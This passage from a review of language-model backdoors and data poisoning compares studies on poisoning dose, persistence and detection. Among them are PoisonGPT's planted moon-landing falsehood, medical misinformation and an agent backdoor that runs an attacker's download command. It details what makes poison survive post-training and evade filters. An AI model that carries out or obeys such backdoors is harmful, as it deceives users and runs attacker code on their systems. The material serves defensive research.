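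A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match its record, so that answers it rates at 70% are right about 70% of the time. Researchers often measure the mismatch as expected calibration error. They sort answers into groups with similar confidence and calculate

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\,\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\right|$$

where $N$ is the total number of answers, $n_m$ is the number in group $m$, $\text{acc}_m$ is the share of them that are right, and $\text{conf}_m$ is their average confidence. If a model is right on 70 of 100 questions and gives every answer a confidence of 72%, the error is 2 points. If a backdoor raises the confidence to 99%, the error becomes 29 points. If a backdoor lowers it to 20%, the error is 50 points. The model still gets 70 questions right in each case.

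Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty is Fragile*, built a backdoor that lowers a model's confidence. They used multiple-choice questions with six options, including "I don't know" and "none of the above". They trained the model to make the probabilities of the six options closer to equal when the trigger was present, while keeping the original answer slightly ahead.

One of their measures of uncertainty was entropy,

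$$H = -\sum_{i} p_i \log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of option $i$. For example, suppose a clean model gives its chosen answer 90% and each of the other five options 2%. The entropy is 0.49. If the trigger changes these figures to 20% and 16%, the entropy rises to 1.79, which is almost the maximum for six options. The chosen answer is the same, but the model now seems to be guessing. (These probabilities are invented.)

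The second measure was conformal prediction, which selects enough options to include the right answer with a chosen probability, so a larger set means more uncertainty. The researchers calculated a success rate for each measure and reported the lower one. An attack succeeded on a question under the first measure if the trigger raised the entropy by any amount, and under the second if the set was larger than the original model's. Using the lower rate matters because a tiny rise in entropy would have no practical effect.

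Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned four models on 2,000 questions, half of them with the trigger, and tested them on a different kind of question. When the trigger was a short text, the backdoor worked on 100% of questions for Qwen2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and on 97.2% for Yi-34B. Accuracy stayed close to normal. Changes in grammar or writing style also worked as triggers, with 100% success in most cases.

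The backdoor carried over less reliably on Mistral. When the prompt asked the model to reason step by step, its success rate fell to 76.8% on Mistral but stayed at 100% on the other three models. On four-option medical exam questions, the success rate fell to 57.2% on Mistral but stayed high on the others.

The defences that Zeng and colleagues tried on Mistral had little effect. Fine-tuning on 2,000 new clean questions left the attack's success rate at 100%, and the ONION filter left it at 98%. Removing 20% of the weights reduced it to 76.8%. The attacker in this study controlled the whole training process and used far more poisoned data than someone supplying a small part of a dataset could, so the results do not show how little poisoned data such an attack needs.

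This backdoor produces false doubt, whereas hallucination usually involves false confidence. Someone who sees a low probability may ignore a correct answer or check it unnecessarily. False confidence in a wrong answer is more dangerous because it removes the warning that would have prompted a check. The same method could in principle push the probability of the chosen answer towards 100%, but Zeng and colleagues did not try this.

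Their method would also be hard to apply to open-ended answers. A multiple-choice question has a short list of options whose probabilities add up to 100%, but a written answer can express the same fact in many ways, and variation between answers may reflect creativity as much as doubt. Zeng and colleagues describe defining and detecting uncertainty in such answers as unsolved problems.

### Falsehoods with no added trigger

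An attacker can also make a model give a false answer to every user who asks a particular question. In *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin (2023) altered GPT-J-6B, an open model from EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the moon. They used Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes a single fact by altering the weights directly, instead of training the model on poisoned examples.

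ROME treats one of the model's weight matrices as a memory that turns the representation of a subject into information about it. If $k$ is the representation of the subject and $v$ is the output that leads to the new answer, the method finds vectors $a$ and $b$ so that

$$W' = W + ab^{\top} \quad\text{and}\quad W'k = v$$

The product $ab^{\top}$ has rank one, the lowest rank a nonzero change to a matrix can have. The vector $b$ is chosen so that the change has little effect on the representations of other subjects. In principle, the edited model gives the false answer about the moon landing and otherwise behaves normally.

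Huynh and Hardouin uploaded the model to Hugging Face under a name that differed from EleutherAI's by one letter. According to the AI Incident Database, the page warned that it did not belong to EleutherAI and that the model was for research only, but did not disclose the false information. They worked for Mithril Security, which was about to launch a tool for proving how a model was made, so they had a commercial reason to stress the danger.

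The edited model's accuracy on the ToxiGen benchmark differed from the original's by only 0.1%. Huynh and Hardouin present this as evidence that benchmarks would not detect the attack. But ToxiGen tests how well a model recognises toxic language, so nobody would expect it to reveal a false fact about space travel. A broad test of factual knowledge would have been better evidence that the edit didn't change the model's other factual answers, though it too would not detect the edit unless it included a question about the moon landing.

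Later work tested weight editing on many more facts. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, planted false medical claims by altering 1.1% of a model's weights, and tested the method on 1,025 claims. The model maintained its performance on other medical tasks. Weight editing has therefore worked in more than a single demonstration, but it still requires an attacker who can change the model itself.

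### Medical misinformation in pretraining data

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, studied an attacker who can only add text to the pretraining data. They put false medical information into a popular training dataset and trained models on it. According to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, harmful completions rose by 4.8% when misinformation made up 0.001% of the training data, while scores on standard benchmarks did not change.

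In a collection of 100 billion tokens, 0.001% is a million tokens, or several novels' worth of text. An attacker would need to publish that much where a developer is likely to collect it. The effect is also much smaller than the success rates for fine-tuning backdoors. A rise of 4.8% leaves most answers unchanged, but a widely used medical model could still give many people bad advice.

"Harmful" here means medically dangerous, whereas for a jailbreak backdoor it means forbidden. A filter for forbidden subjects would miss the answer, which is about a permitted subject and harmful only because it is wrong.

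Alber and colleagues therefore proposed comparing a model's answers with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between things such as drugs and diseases. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* gives the method's recall as 91.9% and its precision as 81.3%. Recall is the share of harmful answers that the method catches, and precision is the share of flagged answers that really are harmful. The usual way to combine them is

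$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The review gives an $F_1$ of 85.7%, but its precision and recall figures give 86.3%, so at least one of the figures is probably slightly wrong. At these rates, if 100 of 1,000 answers were harmful, the method would catch about 92 of them and wrongly flag about 21 others. If harmful answers are rarer in practice than in the test, a larger share of the flags will be false alarms.

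The method checks the answer itself, so it could be applied to a backdoor in the same way as to ordinary mistakes, without any information about whether the model was poisoned or what the trigger might be. But it only covers the kinds of facts that the database records. It would miss a false claim about a fast-food company, and it would catch an invented drug only if it flags unknown names.

### Whether a subject is already a trigger

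PoisonGPT was edited to give a false answer only when someone asks about the moon landing. This looks like a backdoor if a topic can be a trigger. Red Hat Research's *LLM Forensics* instead calls such edits fact injection attacks, a term that could apply whether or not they are backdoors.

The subject can reasonably be called a trigger, because the model behaves normally until that subject comes up, and a developer who tests it only on other subjects will not see the problem. In the supplement to their study, Alber and colleagues divide medical concepts into those they attacked and those they left alone as controls. Comparing the two groups is much like comparing a backdoored model's answers with and without a trigger.

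But this use of the word would count every false belief as a backdoor. A model may get a composer's date of birth wrong because it was trained on a website with the wrong date, and it will repeat the mistake only when someone asks about that composer. Nobody would call this a backdoor, and the model would behave the same way if an attacker had put the wrong date on the website deliberately.

A topic is a real trigger if the attacker could have chosen it separately from the behaviour. In BackdoorLLM, a topic made the model refuse harmless requests. That topic is a real trigger because a model can refuse requests on any subject, and the attacker picked one. A false statement about who first walked on the moon naturally belongs in answers about the moon landing, so the subject is part of the claim and not a separate trigger.

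A practical test for a backdoor is to ask the same question with and without the suspected trigger. The model has a backdoor if only one of its answers is true and the trigger does not change which answer is true. The table applies this test to the main examples.

| Example | What activates the falsehood | Can the condition be removed without changing the subject? | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
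| Khilar's capital cities | A short phrase added to the question | Yes, and the answer becomes correct | Backdoor |
| Dong and colleagues' adapter | A request for a drug, added to a medical question | Yes, and the invented drug almost never appears | Backdoor |
| *AutoBackdoor* with a subject trigger | A question about AI companies | No | Uncertain |
| *PoisonGPT* | A question about the first person on the moon | No | Triggerless poisoning |
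| Alber and colleagues' models | A question about an attacked medical subject | No | Triggerless poisoning |

*AutoBackdoor* is an uncertain case because the researchers did not ask their models directly about McDonald's. If a model also calls McDonald's an AI company when asked directly, it has acquired a false belief, much like PoisonGPT's. If it correctly describes McDonald's as a restaurant chain and makes the false claim only in answers about AI companies, the topic of AI companies is acting as a trigger.

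The classification affects what a developer can learn by asking questions. PoisonGPT gives its false answer to anyone who asks about the moon landing, so a developer can find it by testing that fact. There are far too many facts to test them all, however. If the false answer also requires a separate trigger, a developer who asks about the right fact without the trigger will get a true answer.

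## How much poisoned data each objective needs and how long it lasts

In a few studies, researchers used similar methods to plant backdoors with different objectives. This allows a fairer comparison of how much poisoned data each objective needs and how long each backdoor lasts.

### Four objectives in one pretraining experiment

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, from scratch on 100 billion tokens each. They poisoned 0.1% of the tokens, or 100 million, and trained separate models for each of four objectives. Three were backdoors in which a fixed trigger made the model output gibberish, repeat its prompt, or comply with harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and made the model favour one product over a competitor, or give the wrong answer to a factual comparison such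 as which of two rivers is longer.

The poisoned documents imitated chats but did not use the finished model's chat format, because an outside attacker would not know it. The researchers then turned each model into an assistant with supervised fine-tuning and DPO, using examples of helpful and safe responses. They called an attack persistent if it still had a measurable effect after this training, compared with a clean model.

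| Objective | What the test measured | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | Share of responses with a perplexity above 100 | Up to 100% with the trigger, and no different from a clean model without it |
| Prompt leaking | Share of the prompt that the model repeated | The larger models leaked more than clean models did under a handwritten attack |
| Changed beliefs (no trigger) | Whether the attacker's statement was more probable than its opposite | A consistent shift towards the attacker's choice |
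| Jailbreaking | Share of responses that a safety classifier marked as unsafe | No consistent increase |

The gibberish test was more demanding than the belief test. The model had to produce gibberish itself, but for beliefs it only had to give a higher probability to one of two sentences that the researchers supplied, so it could pass without ever generating the false claim. The belief test also used new questions about the same 100 comparisons that appeared in the poisoned data, so it measured the effect on those planted claims rather than a general tendency to fabricate.

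Zhang and colleagues tested lower poisoning rates only for gibberish, the attack they had found most potent. A rate of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%, and the effect was still clear at 0.001% but not at 0.0001%. Nobody tested prompt leaking or changed beliefs at the lower rates, and they might also have survived, so these results don't show that gibberish needs less poison than the other objectives.

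An attacker would struggle to get 100 million poisoned tokens into a training dataset. Zhang and colleagues argue that it is possible, citing an estimate that someone could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia just before a snapshot is taken. Wikipedia makes up 4.3% of the dataset they used, so this would poison up to 0.27% of the dataset. That would take vandalism on an enormous scale, so it matters that a gibberish backdoor needs far less poisoned data.

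### A failed jailbreak that degraded the output

When the trigger followed a harmful request, the jailbreak backdoor still often made the models produce incoherent text. The safety classifier did not count this text as harmful, so the attack failed as a jailbreak. Because it made the responses useless, its effect was closer to that of a denial-of-service backdoor.

Zhang and colleagues tested the trigger after harmful requests and do not report whether this accidental effect also spoiled answers to ordinary questions. If it didn't, it would affect only people asking for something harmful.

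Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may not have been capable enough to write a coherent answer to an unsafe request. The models were trained on only about 5% of the data that a full run would use, and the largest averaged 51% on eight benchmarks, compared with 63% for a fully trained model of the same size. A sample from before post-training supports this explanation. The jailbroken model was already rambling, so post-training may have had little to erase, whereas the models trained to leak prompts or favour a product did so almost perfectly. But this is one printed sample, and the researchers describe safety training as having overwritten the backdoor.

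### A fixed number of documents

All of these models trained on the same amount of data, so a lower poisoning rate always meant fewer poisoned documents. The experiment therefore could not show whether the rate or the number of poisoned documents mattered. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, separated the two by giving larger models more clean data while keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed.

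The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, which gave eight combinations of model size and dataset size. They trained each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, running each setup three times, for a total of 72 models.

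The attack aimed to make the model produce gibberish, and it counted as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. With 100, the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data for the 13-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest model on its standard dataset.

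The attacker needed no more poisoned documents for the largest dataset than for the smaller ones. If the required share had stayed at 0.0035%, the largest dataset would have needed 9.1 million poisoned tokens, or about 5,400 documents of the same average length. That dataset held 260 billion tokens, and developers now train on trillions, so applying the constant number to current models is an extrapolation.

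### The two gibberish results in tokens

The lowest poisoning rate that clearly worked for Zhang and colleagues was 0.001%, about six times the rate that worked on Souly and colleagues' largest model. The numbers of poisoned tokens in the two studies are much closer.

| Experiment | No clear backdoor | Working backdoor | Tested after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.0001%, or 100,000 tokens | 0.001%, or 1 million tokens | Yes |
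| Souly and colleagues | 100 documents, or about 168,000 tokens | 250 documents, or about 420,000 tokens | No |

Both results are consistent with a threshold between 168,000 and 420,000 tokens. Zhang and colleagues changed the rate tenfold at each step, so they could not have located the threshold more precisely.

But the two experiments measured the backdoor at different stages of training. Souly and colleagues tested gibberish on pretrained models and never trained those models into assistants. A backdoor from a million poisoned tokens survived post-training, but it is unknown whether one from 250 documents would. Neither study varied the length of the poisoned documents, so an attack's success might depend on the number of documents, the number of tokens, or both.

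### Language switching and harmful compliance

Souly and colleagues tested two more objectives in different models. In the first, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, which is more specific than producing gibberish because the text has to stay coherent. They continued pretraining a partly trained version of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, with between 0.1% and 5% of the data poisoned. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

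How the poisoned examples were spread across training also had some effect. A model updates its weights after each batch of examples, and it needed more poisoned examples when many of them fell in the same batch. The researchers suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour. In one test, four batches of 1,024 examples, all of them poisoned, produced a high success rate whether the model was a quarter, half or almost all of the way through pretraining. Packing the examples together was inefficient, so the total of 4,096 can't be compared with the 250 gibberish documents.

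The second objective was harmful compliance. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests normally and comply when the trigger was present. They varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and fitted a formula to the results:

$$\text{ASR} = 0.86 \times n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

Here ASR is the attack success rate, $n$ is the dataset size and $\beta$ is the number of poisoned examples. As $\beta$ grows, the exponent approaches zero, so dataset size stops mattering. By this formula, an attacker needs only three or four more poisoned examples to reach the same success rate with a dataset of 100,000 examples as with one of 1,000.

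The formula is only a rough guide. Its maximum is 86%, but one model with 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000 complied with 96% of triggered requests. The researchers also warn that other formulas could fit the same data.

When both experiments were repeated on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, language switching passed 80% success with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate, which sets how much each update changes the weights, mattered far more than dataset size. At the highest learning rate, 20 poisoned examples were enough, and at one-sixteenth of that rate it took 90. An attacker who only supplies data does not control the learning rate. A fourfold difference between two studies may also come from their learning rates rather than their objectives.

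These experiments show that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data for backdoors that cause gibberish, language switching or harmful compliance. They do not show that the number is the same for all three, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more poisoned data.

### How fast clean training removes a backdoor

Souly and colleagues also tracked the language-switching backdoor as pretraining continued on clean data. Its success rate fell slowly from almost 100%, and how fast it fell depended on how they had arranged the poison. With one arrangement, the rate dropped faster at first than with another but was higher after 3,000 steps. A single figure for persistence can therefore mislead, because the ranking of two backdoors may depend on when they are measured.

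Clean training also made the backdoor harder to set off by accident, which helps the attacker. Some freshly poisoned models reacted to strings that merely resembled the trigger. Further clean training quickly corrected this, and the real trigger kept working, although the backdoor became weaker.

The harmful-compliance backdoor was less durable when followed by enough clean data. When all the poisoned data came at the start of fine-tuning, training on 100,000 harmless examples afterwards brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero. Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples can't be expected to have the same effect.

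To imitate safety training, the researchers then taught models with the language-switching backdoor to answer in English even when the question was in German. This cut the backdoor's success rate to almost zero on Pythia, and to below 30% on GPT-3.5-turbo with as few as 100 examples. The test favours the defender, because the new examples opposed the exact behaviour the attacker had chosen, and a developer who did not suspect language switching would have no reason to write them.

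### Refusal and jailbreaking after fine-tuning

Li and colleagues' benchmark, BackdoorLLM, compares backdoor objectives planted through fine-tuning. The table shows the attack success rate averaged over five triggers, first with the trigger and then without it. These averages are recalculated from the paper's individual results because a few of its printed averages are wrong.

| Model | Sentiment steering | Refusal of harmless requests | Jailbreaking |
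|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 33% / 2% | 84% / 1% | 84% / 34% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 57% / 2% | 90% / 1% | 90% / 10% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 49% / 4% | 82% / 0% | 84% / 36% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 53% / 1% | 85% / 0% | 89% / 58% |

With the trigger present, refusal and jailbreaking were about equally successful on every model, though jailbreaking started from a higher baseline. Steering did worse on average because its success varied widely with the trigger, from 9% to 92% on Mistral. These figures measure each backdoor's strength after a given amount of training, not the smallest amount of poisoned data that would have worked.

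Li and colleagues then fine-tuned the backdoored Llama-2-7B-Chat models on clean data. The average success rate of the refusal backdoors fell from 84% to 38%, while that of the jailbreaking backdoors was still 84%. The paper gives a starting rate of 96% for jailbreaking, but that column repeats its results for sentiment classification. Other defences produced a similar gap. CROW, for example, cut the refusal rate to 5% but left the jailbreaking rate at 86%.

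Zhang and colleagues found roughly the reverse. The backdoor that made the model useless survived later training, but the jailbreak did not. Li and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning weakened the model's safety training in general. If so, part of the 84% would come from the model becoming more likely to comply with any request, but their paper does not give the success rate without the trigger after each defence.

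How long a backdoor lasts may depend more on the content of the later training than on the backdoor's objective. Zhang and colleagues' post-training included safe responses to harmful requests, which directly oppose a jailbreak. Fine-tuning on ordinary questions with good answers opposes a habit of refusing. The test in which models learned to answer German questions in English fits the same pattern.

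Two results fit this explanation less well. Gibberish survived post-training even though every fluent answer in the data was training against it, and Souly and colleagues removed harmful compliance by training on examples that contained no harmful requests. The quantity of data could explain both results, since Zhang and colleagues used 100 million poisoned tokens and Souly and colleagues used 100,000 clean examples. No experiment has varied the content and the quantity of later training separately for several objectives.

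The trigger also affected how long a backdoor lasted. When the trigger was a topic, the refusal rate fell from 99% to 11% after clean fine-tuning. When it was a single word, the rate started slightly lower, at 95%, but fell only to 70%.

### A backdoor that runs a command

The pretraining objectives so far all concern what a model writes. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, by researchers at Berkeley, Illinois, Anthropic and elsewhere, tested a backdoor meant to make a model take an action. The researchers trained agents that carry out users' requests by writing computer commands. When the trigger appeared, the agent was supposed to write a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker.

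The trigger was either a rare string or any file path containing a certain company's name, which could appear in the user's own request. The table shows the results after all post-training, with 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned.

| Model size | File path, any of 32 samples | File path, each sample | Rare string, any of 32 samples | Rare string, each sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
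| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

In the paper's main result, the agent wrote the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of prompts. The rate for a single attempt is 50.9%, which is closer to the risk to one user making one request. The 32-attempt rate is more relevant to an attacker who needs only one success among many users.

The two measures together also show that success was uneven. If every prompt with the rare string had the same 1.8% chance each time, the share that succeeded at least once in 32 attempts would be

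$$1 - (1 - 0.018)^{32} \approx 44\%$$

The actual share was 10.5%, so the successes must have clustered on a small group of prompts.

The file path's large apparent advantage over the rare string as a trigger may come partly from the kind of request. Prompts with a file path asked for help setting up a system, where downloading and running a program can be a normal step. For the rare string, the researchers had removed requests to download or install anything. They found almost no false alarms on other prompts, but they do not report results for the same set-up requests without the file path.

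This backdoor persisted through post-training. On the largest model, success with the file path, counted over 32 samples, was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Before fine-tuning taught the model to act as an agent, success averaged only 30.2%, because the model had not yet learned the format of user requests.

The way the researchers wrote the poison made an even larger difference. Some documents imitated conversations in which an assistant obeyed the trigger, while others stated the connection between trigger and command as a fact. On the largest model with the file-path trigger, the imitation conversations achieved 3.2% and the factual statements 92.7%. Testing only the conversations would have suggested that this objective barely survives post-training. Zhang and colleagues' failed jailbreak also relied on imitation conversations,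 so its failure may partly reflect the form of the poison.

### Gibberish and commands at similar doses

The agent experiments also included much smaller amounts of poison, which allows a rough comparison with the gibberish backdoors. Comparing only the number of documents is misleading, because the agent documents were shorter, at about 200 tokens each.

| Objective | Poisoned documents | Poisoned tokens | Result |
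|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | 100 | About 168,000 | No working backdoor |
| Gibberish | 250 | About 420,000 | Worked at every model size |
| Command | 250 | About 50,000 | 0% at every model size |
| Command, rare string, 4 billion parameters | 2,500 | About 500,000 | 1.4% in any of 32 samples |
| Command, rare string, 4 billion parameters | 50,000 | About 10 million | 0.8% in any of 32 samples |

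Comparing 250 gibberish documents with 2,500 command documents is fairer than comparing 250 of each, because 250 command documents contain only about an eighth as much poison. Even with similar numbers of tokens, the gibberish backdoor did far better. The command backdoor's rate was 1.4% over 32 samples, but only 0.07% per sample.

The comparison has other weaknesses. The gibberish models had no post-training, while the agents had three stages of it. The command results at low doses come from single training runs, which can vary a great deal. In one run, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens, including 50,000 poisoned documents (about 10 million tokens), and the rare string succeeded on 20.8% of prompts. Three models of the same size, trained on ten times as much poison in a larger dataset, averaged 4.0%, with a high of 9.4%. Either the larger dataset diluted the poison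 after all, or chance differences between runs outweighed the dose.

### Whether nonsense is easier because it takes no skill

One possible reason gibberish needs less poisoned data than a jailbreak is that producing random text takes no ability, whereas a jailbroken model has to understand a request and write a coherent answer. If this is right, weak models should also learn gibberish as readily as strong ones, and the results agree. The incoherent jailbreak shows that a backdoored model can produce incoherent answers when it lacks the ability its objective requires.

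BackdoorLLM tested a prompt attack on reasoning that uses misleading worked examples and is not a true backdoor. The attack added a false step to the model's reasoning and aimed for one particular wrong answer. The table shows the results on GSM8K.

| Model | Correct, no attack | Correct, under attack | Attacker's exact wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 21.2% | 1.9% | 8.6% |
| Llama-2-70B | 50.0% | 0.8% | 38.7% |
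| Llama-3-70B | 88.5% | 0.9% | 84.4% |

All three models lost almost all their correct answers, but only the strongest usually gave the answer the attacker wanted, because that required getting the rest of the problem right.

But the skill a behavior requires cannot be the whole explanation. Writing deliberately flawed code takes far more skill than writing nonsense, yet the models in *Sleeper Agents* kept doing it after safety training. This is evidence about how long a backdoor lasts, but little evidence about how much poisoned data it needs, because the researchers planted the backdoor directly by fine-tuning capable models.

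*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* more directly challenges the idea that objectives requiring less skill need less poison. The attacker's command was always the same string, so the agent only had to reproduce it from memory, which takes hardly any skill. Yet this objective needed much more poison than gibberish did, and larger models learned it better.

The precision an objective requires may matter as much as the skill it requires. Almost any random text counts as gibberish, so a model that has learned the behaviour imperfectly still succeeds, but a command fails if one character in its web address is wrong. The agent also had to apply what it had read in ordinary documents to a new kind of task, whereas the pretrained model in the gibberish test had to continue text much like the poisoned documents.

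By this reasoning, an attacker who would accept any drop in answer quality should need less poisoned data than one who wants a particular falsehood. But a useful ability-degradation backdoor also has to keep the answers fluent and plausible, which rules out most of the ways a model can fail. None of these pretraining experiments planted such a backdoor. The evidence comes from post-training, where He and colleagues used about 100 poisoned examples to weaken reasoning and writing. They did not test whether the damage survived further training.

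## What can be detected before the trigger appears

Before anyone uses the trigger, a developer can look for a backdoor in the training data, the model's benchmark scores and the model itself. The attacker's objective is easiest to see in the data, because the poisoned examples usually contain the intended behaviour.

### Filters for harmful and nonsensical data

Developers commonly filter pretraining data to remove duplicates, poor-quality pages and toxic text. In their pretraining study, Zhang and colleagues argue that such filters would catch some of their four attacks more easily than others. Toxicity filters might catch some of the jailbreak examples, and perplexity filters might catch the gibberish. The examples for prompt leaking and changed beliefs would probably pass most filters, because they are ordinary English without the leftover web-page code that many filters look for. OLMo's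 developers, whose dataset Zhang and colleagues used, did not filter Wikipedia articles for toxicity, so harmful text placed there would have avoided that check.

Zhang and colleagues did not test this argument, but a later experiment supports the part about harmful content. In *Wolf Hidden in Sheep's Conversations*, Kong, Fang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on 500 examples, 10% of them poisoned with one of five published jailbreak attacks. They then repeated the training after using a safety classifier to remove every example with an estimated risk above 5%. Without the filter, the poisoned versions of Llama-3-8B complied with 64% to 75% of harmful requests containing the trigger. With the filter, they complied with 1% to 17%, compared with 4% for a model trained on clean data.

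The unfiltered models also complied with 66% to 73% of harmful requests that lacked the trigger. The poison had broken their safety training in general, so an ordinary safety test would have exposed it. The 5% threshold is strict and would probably remove many innocent examples about medicine or crime from a large dataset. Kong and colleagues showed that attackers can also plant harmful-content backdoors with harmless-looking data, so a safety filter cannot rule out a harmful objective.

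A perplexity filter should easily find gibberish, since random text can have a perplexity in the tens of thousands. But *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) reports that published pipelines for cleaning training data don't include such a filter. Other rules, such as limits on unusual symbols, may still catch some gibberish.

### Poison that reads like ordinary text

A perplexity filter does little against fluent poisoned text. *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025) reports an average perplexity of 7.8 for biased responses and 14.1 for the harmless responses around them, so a filter that discarded the least predictable text would remove the clean data first. The refusals that Shu and colleagues generated were also slightly more predictable than the answers they replaced.

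*Thought-Transfer* (2026) applied the same test to poisoned reasoning, using 100 poisoned and 100 clean samples. A threshold that removed 15% of the poisoned samples also removed 18% of the clean ones, which is no better than removing samples at random. In a dataset of 10,000 examples with 1% poisoned, this threshold would remove 15 poisoned examples and about 1,780 clean ones.

More elaborate filters also missed most of the poisoned examples. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples, designed to make a model leak private training data, with 5,040 ordinary maths examples. It tested several anomaly detectors, set to flag 2% of the examples, and a language model that judged each example's quality. Most configurations caught no poisoned examples. The best had an $F_1$ of 0.378, which means it caught about 38 of the 100 if it flagged about 100 examples.

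Another approach removes the examples with the highest loss during training, on the theory that a model learns ordinary examples faster than poisoned ones. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) tested this on Llama-7B with 10,000 examples, 1% of which taught the model to refuse. Discarding the half with the highest loss removed 48% of the poisoned examples, about the same as discarding half at random. The paper found that refusing is easier for a model to learn than writing a full answer, so the poisoned examples do not keep an unusually high loss.

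These results cover bias, data theft and refusal. For falsehoods, the closest evidence concerns Poison Fountain, a source of deliberately flawed text intended for AI companies' web crawlers. *Anti-AI in the Wild* ran this text through a classifier that selects high-quality pages for pretraining, and 42.6% of it passed, compared with 11.2% of real English pages from an unfiltered web crawl. This shows that good writing is a poor sign of accuracy. It does not show that the classifier scores false text higher than true text of the same quality, because much of a raw crawl is badly written.

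The same study compared three published sets of poisoned data with clean versions of the same material. The shares of poisoned and clean text that survived filtering never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points, and in some cases more of the poisoned text survived. In *Winter Soldier* (2025), however, a quality classifier rated every poisoned text as low quality, but the researchers had not tried to disguise them.

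Poisoned data for an ability-degradation backdoor may be easier to detect than data for a planted falsehood, at least where software can check the answers. A developer could recalculate the answers in a maths dataset and remove the wrong ones, even without suspecting an attack. This check would not catch a dull essay or a preference label that favours the slightly worse of two responses.

### Why benchmark scores barely move

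Standard benchmark questions normally lack the trigger, so they measure clean performance, which the attacker also wants to preserve. Even a backdoor that ruins every triggered answer may leave the benchmark score unchanged.

Benchmarks can still reveal a backdoor's side effects. Hughes, Xing and colleagues trained a few hundred backdoored models to test detection methods, and compared two backdoor objectives, removing refusals and steering sentiment, with fine-tuning on clean data. Accuracy hardly changed on WinoGrande, HellaSwag and ARC, which test common sense and school-level science. On TruthfulQA, the change ranged from a loss of about 7.5 points to a gain of about 10, so fine-tuning had affected behaviour even without the trigger. But a developer could not use the TruthfulQA score to tell whether a model had a backdoor, because it rose for some backdoored models and fell for others.

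The objective affects how visible these side effects are. In *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, Kim and Lee (2026) planted backdoors with two objectives, making the model abusive and making it refuse. They used the same models and the same four kinds of trigger for both, and poisoned 20% of the data each time. They used GPT-4o to judge how many of 218 ordinary instructions each model followed correctly without the trigger.

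| Trigger | Llama-2-7B, abuse | Llama-2-7B, refusal | Qwen3-8B, abuse | Qwen3-8B, refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 57.8% | 57.8% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| A rare token | 54.6% | 48.6% | 84.9% | 70.2% |
| A sentence structure | 56.9% | 48.6% | 83.5% | 87.6% |
| A fixed sentence | 50.9% | 45.0% | 80.7% | 78.0% |
| A writing style | 42.2% | 16.5% | 78.0% | 58.3% |

Refusal backdoors reduced clean accuracy more than abuse backdoors did in seven of the eight comparisons, likely because the backdoors sometimes activated without the trigger. Kim and Lee's abusive training examples still contained correct answers, so a response that insulted the user by mistake could still be marked correct, while a mistaken refusal could not. The largest losses came with the writing-style trigger, probably because ordinary instructions can resemble a style by chance.

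With 218 instructions, each figure has a standard error of 2 to 3.4 points, so the smaller gaps in the table may be noise. The poisoning rate was also very high, and an attacker who poisoned less data would probably cause smaller losses.

A small fall in a benchmark score is hard to interpret even when it is real. Fine-tuning for one purpose often makes a model slightly worse at others, so the developer needs to compare it with a model trained the same way on clean data, which somebody who downloads a finished model seldom has. Confirming a 1-point difference also takes many questions. If two models each score about 70% on separate sets of questions, each needs about 17,000 questions before the difference is twice its standard error. Using the same questions for both models reduces that number. The 2-point fall on MMLU from BrieFool's ability-degradation backdoor at 5% poisoning would be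 easy to miss.

A benchmark may contain the trigger by accident if the trigger is a common topic or a long input. Even then, the score falls only if it measures what the attacker changed. A maths benchmark would reveal a backdoor that damaged reasoning, but not an overthinking backdoor that kept the answers correct, unless the developer also recorded the length of the responses.

### Recovering the trigger by running the model

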